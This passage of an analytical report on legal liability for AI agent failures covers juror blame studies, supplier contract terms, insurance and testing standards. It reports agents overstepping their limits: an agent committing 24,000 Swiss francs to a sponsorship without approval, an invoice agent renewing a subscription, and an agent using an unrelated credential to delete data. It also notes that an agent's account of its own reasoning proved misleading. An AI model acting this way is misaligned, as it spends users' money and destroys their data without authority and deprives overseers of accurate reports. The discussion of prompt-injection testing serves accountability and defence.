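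Only the developer knows what it left out of a model's training, while the deploying firm knows its own systems best. Which party could more easily have prevented a failure therefore depends on the type of failure, and a rule that always held the same party liable would often be wrong. Courts would do better to ask who could most easily have taken the missing precaution.

Companies that do business with each other can partly correct a bad liability rule by agreeing in advance who will bear which losses. Hugging Face, as a stranger, had no chance to negotiate over how OpenAI isolated its tests and no practical way to make OpenAI's models safer. The economic case for making the developer pay is much stronger when the loss falls on a stranger than in a dispute between a developer and its own customer.

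Another argument for strict liability applies even if neither the company nor the injured person could have prevented the loss. In a 1944 California case, Justice Roger Traynor wrote that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost across everyone who buys the product. A large AI company can do this more easily than a person who has lost ten years of photographs.

### Finding where the agent left its task

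Yao proposes that courts focus on how the person and the agent worked together, and check the interaction log for where the agent departed from what the person had authorised.

Yao's proposal distinguishes three situations and links each to existing law. If a person controls the AI step by step, ordinary rules on defective products and warnings apply. If the person and the agent plan together, courts can borrow from the law on independent contractors and professional advice, where liability depends on who controlled the work and who relied on whose expertise. The third situation, which Yao calls "autonomous drift", is when the agent changes its own goals or takes unapproved steps without checking with the person. The closest comparison is an employee who abandons the job to do something else, since the employer usually isn't liable for what the employee does then. Yao pairs this rule with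 strict product liability, which would shift responsibility towards the company that built the agent.

One of Yao's cases shows how hard the boundary can be to draw. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He had authorised the agent to contact people and let it choose how. Yao's test is whether the sponsorship was part of a plan they shared or a method the agent chose and never presented to him. The same test would flag the attempt by OpenAI's invoice agent to renew a subscription.

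Under this approach, the PocketOS agent probably departed from its task when it used a token from an unrelated file. That would weaken the claim that Crane was entirely to blame, although he could still be at fault for leaving the token there.

Yao also proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers. Agents would have to check the limits they were given, disclose their uncertainty, confirm important steps with the user and keep detailed logs. These requirements are sensible, and several match what the companies already try to build.

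The approach depends on courts being able to get the log and learn enough from it. A log can show when an agent strayed from its task, but it often can't show whether the model's training or the harness's instructions caused this. In a dispute between Anthropic and Cursor, a court would also need evidence of how the same model behaves in other harnesses. The agent's own explanation may be misleading, as Anthropic found when it relied on Mythos 5's reasoning.

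### How mock jurors divide the blame

In the United States, juries often decide each party's share of the fault. Nguyen and colleagues studied how jurors might divide fault when an AI system is involved. They recruited 199 US participants online and gave each two of four stories: a faked kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. In the data-loss story, an AI system deleted files on a shared server. The victim managed the server and had ignored two emails recommending backups and labels.

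The participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user who gave the AI its instructions, the company that supplied the AI, and the AI system. The study uses "deployer" for the supplier, not for a customer that puts someone else's agent to work. The researchers then told participants that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. Finally, they taught them some legal rules and let them revise their answers while a calculator showed how much each party would pay.

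Of the 190 participants whose answers passed the researchers' checks on both stories, 69 (36%) put some blame on the AI system. Participants were more likely to blame the AI in stories where its supplier had helped to cause the harm. They blamed it in 37% of the answers about lost data and 9.5% of the answers about the weight-loss plan.

When participants could no longer blame the AI, they often assigned its share of the blame to someone other than its supplier. Three participants who first gave the same answer about the leaked manuscript revised it in different ways.

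| | Victim | Supplier | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One participant's second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | Not allowed |
| Another's second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | Not allowed |
| The third's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | Not allowed |

The first of these participants moved all the AI's blame to the supplier. The second raised everyone's share proportionally. The third blamed the supplier less than before and the victim much more, which would reduce the victim's compensation.

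Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage". Blame leaked to the victim or the user in 71 of 97 answers (73%) if the supplier should absorb the AI's whole share, and in 26 of 95 (27%) if every share should be scaled up in proportion. The lower figure is better evidence of a problem, because US courts commonly scale shares proportionally when one party can't pay, and many jurors may reasonably think that the supplier isn't responsible for everything its AI does.

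Even the 27% may include some ordinary inconsistency, because every participant lost the option of blaming the AI and no comparison group answered the same question twice. The participants also read short stories alone and online, whereas real jurors hear evidence from both sides and have to agree on a verdict.

The last stage tested whether people change their view of the facts when they know the legal consequences. Some US rules bar victims from recovering anything once their share of the fault reaches a threshold. Under one, a victim who is 49% at fault can recover 51% of the loss, but a victim who is 50% at fault gets nothing. One participant who had assigned 50% of the fault to the data-loss victim lowered it to 49% after learning the rule, and gave nearly the same explanation as before.

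Such changes were rare. Participants who learned about a threshold crossed it in 10 of 258 answers (3.9%), compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) among those who hadn't. None of the four rules had a statistically clear effect on its own. Together they raised the share of answers on the victim's side of the threshold by 3.9 points, though the margin of error puts the increase anywhere between almost zero and 7.6 points.

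The researchers use these results to argue for joint and several liability among suppliers and users who were careless with generative AI. Suppose a victim loses $100,000 and is 1% at fault, a wealthy supplier is 1% at fault and a user with no money is 98% at fault. If each pays only its own share, the victim collects $1,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect $99,000 from the supplier. The EU's directive already takes this approach when several companies are liable for the same damage.

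The proposal would protect victims when jurors shift blame from an AI system to a user who can't pay. It would be hard on a supplier that was barely at fault, and Nguyen and colleagues accept that it could slow smaller companies. It also would not help victims who are themselves blamed, as happened in 23 of the 97 answers without any blame shifting to the user.

The experiment didn't test how jurors would divide fault between a model's developer and another company that builds a product on the model. Nguyen and colleagues regard this division mainly as a matter of contract, since both are likely to be corporations that can agree on how to split liability before any harm occurs or in a settlement afterwards.

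## Contracts, insurance and outside testing

When one company supplies an agent and another deploys it, their contract often determines who pays for the agent's mistakes, regardless of fault. Anthropic, OpenAI and Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, all publish standard contracts for business customers. (According to Anysphere's website, Cursor is now Grok Build, but the contracts still name Anysphere as the supplier.) These contracts leave most of the cost of an agent's mistakes with the customer, though a large customer may be able to negotiate better terms.

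### Responsibility for what an agent does

OpenAI has the most explicit clause. Its *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, include a section on "dots and agentic features", where dots are autonomous agents. Under the terms, the customer decides what access, authority and instructions the agents get, and is responsible for the actions they take and the content they share. The customer must also set appropriate limits, review the agents' actions and monitor its accounts. The *Provision record* from ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, dates these new responsibilities to September 30.

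If the invoice agent ran on these features and renewed the document-signing subscription, OpenAI's service terms would make the firm responsible for the payment, and the firm would have to raise any error with its bank or payment provider. OpenAI's security guide already advised that the deploying firm was responsible for the outcome, but the terms make that responsibility contractual.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* have no clause about agents, but their general rules make the customer responsible for all activity under its account and for deciding when a person should review Claude's output before anyone uses it. The review rule suits a chatbot better than an agent. When Claude Code runs a command moments after the model writes it, nobody has time to review it first, so the customer's only real decision is which permission settings to choose.

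Under both Anysphere's *Terms of Service* and its *Master Services Agreement*, anyone who enables a feature that runs code without manual review assumes all the risks, including data loss. Anysphere agrees to label such features clearly.

The clause plainly covers Cursor's "Run Everything" mode. It's less clear whether it covers Auto-review, Cursor's recommended default, which also runs many commands without asking. A customer could argue that it never "enabled" a setting that Anysphere made the default. That seems fair, since a supplier that recommends a setting should bear some of the risk of using it. But the wording favours Anysphere if the customer selected the mode.

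### What the suppliers indemnify

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from a legal claim. All three suppliers offer one, but only for claims that the product or its output infringes someone's intellectual property. The supplier may pay for the lawsuit if an agent copies a competitor's code, but the indemnity doesn't apply if the agent leaks personal data and the people affected sue the customer.

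CoSAI cites a small claim of this kind, in which Air Canada had to pay a customer $812.02 after its chatbot misdescribed the airline's bereavement policy. An airline that bought a chatbot on any of these three contracts couldn't recover that money under the indemnity, because the claim didn't involve intellectual property.

Even the intellectual property cover has conditions that matter for agents. OpenAI withdraws its cover for output if the customer disabled or ignored any "relevant" safety feature. Anysphere withdraws its cover if the customer disabled any safety system in the product, relevant or not. A firm that switched off Cursor's sandbox might therefore lose its protection against a copyright claim, even though the sandbox does nothing to prevent copying. Anthropic excludes claims to the extent that they arise from combining Claude's output with technology or content from elsewhere,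 and developers combine most agent-written code with other code.

Customers also have to indemnify their suppliers. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement requires customers to cover third-party claims related to any application they build on its API. In the earlier example of a consumer in Spain whose agent deletes family photographs, EU law would let the consumer collect the full amount from either the harness provider or the model developer. If the model developer were OpenAI and the consumer collected from it, OpenAI could then try to recover the money from the harness provider under this clause.

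Anthropic asks less of its customers, who cover claims about the data they supply and about uses that break Anthropic's rules, but not every claim related to their application. Two harness providers could therefore pay different amounts for the same accident, depending on whose model they built on.

### A $200,000 loss

All three suppliers limit which losses they will pay for and how much they will pay in total. In a hypothetical example, a car rental software firm spends $2,000 a month on a coding agent, and the agent deletes its live database. The firm loses $120,000 in revenue, pays $50,000 in refunds and spends $30,000 on staff time to rebuild its records.

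| Standard terms | Cap on liability | Most the firm could recover | Share of the loss | If the feature was in beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fees for the previous 12 months | $24,000 | 12% | $1,000 |
| OpenAI | Payments over the previous 12 months | $24,000 | 12% | Nothing |
| Anysphere, *Terms of Service* | Payments over the previous 6 months, or $100 if that is more | $12,000 | 6% | Nothing |

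Anthropic's beta figure comes from its *Service Specific Terms*, which limit its liability for trial services to the lesser of $1,000 or the previous year's fees. OpenAI's cap comes from the May 2025 agreement. ConductAtlas quotes the same exclusion of indirect damages from the version dated January 1, 2026, and its AI-written summary of that version gives the same 12-month cap.

The firm would probably recover less than the table suggests. All three suppliers exclude lost profits, and Anthropic also excludes lost revenue and lost data. That leaves the refunds and the cost of rebuilding the records, and a supplier could argue that these are indirect losses too. The firm would also have to show that the supplier had broken the contract or was otherwise liable.

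OpenAI warrants that its services will work in all material respects as its documentation describes, and Anysphere gives a similar warranty in its master agreement. If Cursor's documented sandbox had been on in the PocketOS case and had failed, a customer with that agreement could have claimed for breach of warranty. By contrast, Anthropic provides its services "as is" and gives no such warranty in its standard commercial terms.

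OpenAI's cap also has an exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Anthropic's only exception is for the indemnities, although its cap applies only as far as the law allows. So if a supplier ignored repeated warnings about a dangerous fault, an OpenAI customer would have a clearer route to full compensation than an Anthropic customer.

The beta terms matter more for agents than for older software because suppliers often release new safeguards as previews. Claude Code's auto mode began as a research preview, and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is in public beta. If the standard terms apply, a firm that relied on either safeguard while it was in preview or beta could recover at most $1,000 from Anthropic for a failure.

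There is a reasonable case for liability caps. A supplier that charges $2,000 a month doesn't know whether a customer's database is worth $10,000 or $10 million, but the customer does and can keep backups accordingly. Anysphere says it wouldn't offer its service on these terms without the limits. If liability were unlimited, suppliers would probably charge much more or refuse small customers with valuable data.

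But a cap also weakens the supplier's reason to prevent harm. If the deletion has a 1% chance of happening in a year, the firm's expected loss is $2,000, while the supplier's expected liability under a $24,000 cap is at most $240. Spending $500 per customer to prevent the deletion would be well worth it overall, but the contract alone gives the supplier no reason to do so. Competition partly corrects this, because a customer that leaves after a disaster takes $24,000 a year with it, and others may follow. However, customers must be able to tell that the supplier was at fault, which is often difficult.

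Liability caps scale with the customer's spending rather than with risk. A bank that spends $1 million a month would have a $12 million cap under Anthropic's terms, even if its agents only summarised meetings. A small company that spends little would get very little protection for an irreplaceable database.

These limits apply only between the parties to the contract, so they affect a firm like PocketOS, which bought its agent from Anysphere, but don't restrict claims from a third party such as Hugging Face. In the master agreement, Anysphere disclaims implied warranties on behalf of itself and the companies that supply its AI models. Anthropic's standard terms cover services that its customers build into products for others, so Anysphere may have a contract claim against Anthropic when Anysphere's users don't.

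Anthropic and OpenAI also send most disputes with business customers to private arbitration. An arbitrator rather than a jury would therefore usually divide the blame between the supplier and the customer, and other customers may never learn the decision.

### What an insurer would need to know

The firm in the example has to bear at least $176,000 of its loss or insure against it. Whether an existing policy would pay depends on its wording, particularly whether it covers lost data and whether it excludes losses caused by AI. A firm should check both before it gives an agent access to live systems.

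If the chance of a deletion were 1% a year, an insurer would need about $1,760 a year to cover the $176,000, plus its costs and profit. At 3%, it would need $5,280 plus the same additions. Incident counts such as Cyera's aren't enough to determine which rate is right.

Losses that happen together are a bigger problem. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 such firms. If their accidents are independent, it can expect about ten claims a year and would get more than 20 less than once every 500 years. But if all the firms run the same model in the same harness, one bad update could produce hundreds of claims in a week. An insurer can protect itself by limiting how many customers of one supplier it covers, or by capping the total it pays for losses from a single cause. Either would make it harder for users of the most popular agents to get cover.

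Insurance can also make a customer less careful, because someone else pays for its mistakes. Insurers usually respond by leaving the customer with part of each loss and requiring certain precautions. For agents, an insurer could require narrow credentials, backups that the agent can't delete, and a ban on modes that bypass permission checks. These conditions are fairly easy to verify. How often the model exceeds its authority would be much harder to verify, and the insurer would need test results that it could trust.

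### Testing under the supplier's terms

A firm that wants to test an agent itself should read its contract first. Anysphere forbids customers to "probe, scan or attempt to penetrate" its service. In its 2025 agreement, OpenAI forbids them to bypass protective measures or safety mitigations. Suppliers need rules like these against attackers, but a firm could arguably break them with an ordinary test of whether an injected instruction can get past a classifier. It should get written permission before running such a test.

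Anysphere also lets customers share benchmark results only if they include everything others need to replicate the test. This rule discourages misleading comparisons, but it also stops customers from sharing results from useful tests with secret scenarios, like the one by Trajectory Labs.

Testers who work with a supplier's permission can see more, but they don't all examine the same thing. Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark tested models, Trajectory Labs tested whole products, Apollo Research tested a single classifier, and METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident inside OpenAI.

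An employer can't learn from this work, or from the audits that suppliers share with customers, whether its own expense agent will wait for confirmation. OpenAI gives customers a copy of its independent security audit reports on written request, in confidence and at most once a year. The audits cover the design and effectiveness of OpenAI's security controls, which matter if someone steals the employer's data from OpenAI's servers, but they don't measure how often an agent follows a malicious instruction in an invoice.

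Published test results may not help a customer in a dispute. Anthropic's standard terms say that the contract and the documents it incorporates are the parties' entire understanding. A low attack success rate in a system card is therefore evidence about the product, but probably not a promise the customer can enforce. An OpenAI customer has a somewhat better argument, because OpenAI's warranty refers to its documentation, which OpenAI defines to include documentation it makes public. A system card might count as documentation, but so might OpenAI's statement that Auto-review isn't a guarantee of security, which would weaken the customer's claim.

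A firm that depends on a particular test result should try to have it written into the contract. The clause would need to name the versions of the model and harness, the settings and the test, and require retesting when the supplier changes any of them. Small customers will rarely have the bargaining power to get such a clause, which is one argument for a public standard.

### Model, harness or deployment

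Such a standard could certify the model, the harness or each deployment. Testing the model is cheapest per customer, because the developer pays once and every customer benefits. Only the developer can connect a failure to a training decision, such as the removal of the boundary exercises from Mythos 5. But testing the model does not cover the software around it, and attack success rates vary so much between harnesses that a certificate for the model alone could badly mislead a firm that runs the model in an untested harness.

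In a United Nations University report, Liu calls for "risk-tiered harness assurance" in public procurement and in the checks that products must pass before sale, so that riskier uses would require stronger evidence. Buyers would receive a description of the harness that lists the agent's tools and the actions that need approval, and explains how the harness limits credentials and how an interrupted task resumes. Liu also wants the model and harness tested together.

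He bases part of his case on capability, citing an experiment in which an iterative loop around GPT-3.5 raised its score on HumanEval, a coding test, from 48.1% to 95.1%, above GPT-4's score without a loop. This is good evidence that the software around a model can matter more than the model for getting work done. The experiments that ran the same attacks in several harnesses are stronger evidence for testing the safety of a model and its harness together.

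Testing time grows with the number of harness-model pairs. A supplier with three harnesses and four models has 12 pairs. *V³AST-Bench* needed roughly 93 hours of running time per pair, so a full round would take about 1,116 hours, and each new model would add another 279. A company the size of Cursor's maker can manage that, but a volunteer project may not be able to. Liu worries that institutions with few resources will depend on hosted systems they can't inspect, and proposes investment in open harnesses they could examine and adapt. Without that investment, mandatory testing could make the problem worse by driving out small and open-source suppliers.

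Testing a harness also doesn't cover the files and accounts a customer connects to it. Cursor could have passed every test and still found PocketOS's account-wide token in an unrelated file. Only an assessment of the deployment would have caught that, because only the deploying firm has the real files, credentials and permissions to examine.

Testing every deployment is the most relevant option but the most expensive in total, because each firm has to repeat the work, and repeat it again when its supplier updates the model. It is also poor at finding rare failures. To be 95% confident that an agent fails in fewer than 1% of cases, a firm needs about 299 independent test runs without a failure. To be equally confident that it fails in fewer than one case in 10,000, the firm needs about 30,000. Few firms could run that many realistic tests, yet an agent that failed once in 10,000 cases would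 soon fail if it handled thousands of invoices a week.

A fixed rule, such as one that rejects any payment without a matching approval, needs only a few well-chosen tests, including a changed amount and an expired approval. It therefore makes sense for developers to test for tendencies that come from training, and for the company that combines a model with a harness to publish attack and overreach rates for that pair at its default settings. Deploying firms should concentrate on the hard limits that prevent their worst losses. This would still leave gaps where a firm can't express a limit as a rule, but none of the three kinds of assurance would cover those cases well alone.

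### The evidence a buyer can request

CoSAI has the most practical list of what to ask for. The amount of evidence increases with the agent's autonomy.

| How people supervise the agent | Evidence to collect |
|---|---|
| A person starts every action | A list of the tools the agent may use, and standard logs |
| A person approves or supervises its actions | Proof that approvals or guardrails work, records of the agent's reasoning and of attempts to cross its limits, and override tests every quarter |
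| A person steps in only when necessary, or not at all | Regular reviews of permissions, complete action logs including messages between agents, and tests of the kill switch and of each stage of escalation |

For fully autonomous agents, CoSAI adds continuous monitoring data and an exercise at least every quarter in which testers attack the agent's decision-making.

CoSAI also sets a minimum for what each type of supplier should provide. A model provider should provide model cards, documentation of its training data, bias evaluations, adversarial test results and a list of the software components it uses. A cloud provider should provide a summary of its penetration tests, its incident response commitments and a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an independent auditor describes how well a company's security controls worked over a period.

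The minimum for a company that supplies agents is weaker. It consists of a SOC 2 Type II report and documentation of how the agent behaves and how to override it. It doesn't include adversarial test results, although CoSAI lists safety tests elsewhere among the evidence for the application layer. A buyer that asked Anysphere only for the minimum could learn how to stop Cursor and how well the company protects its servers, but not how often Claude exceeds its instructions in Cursor.
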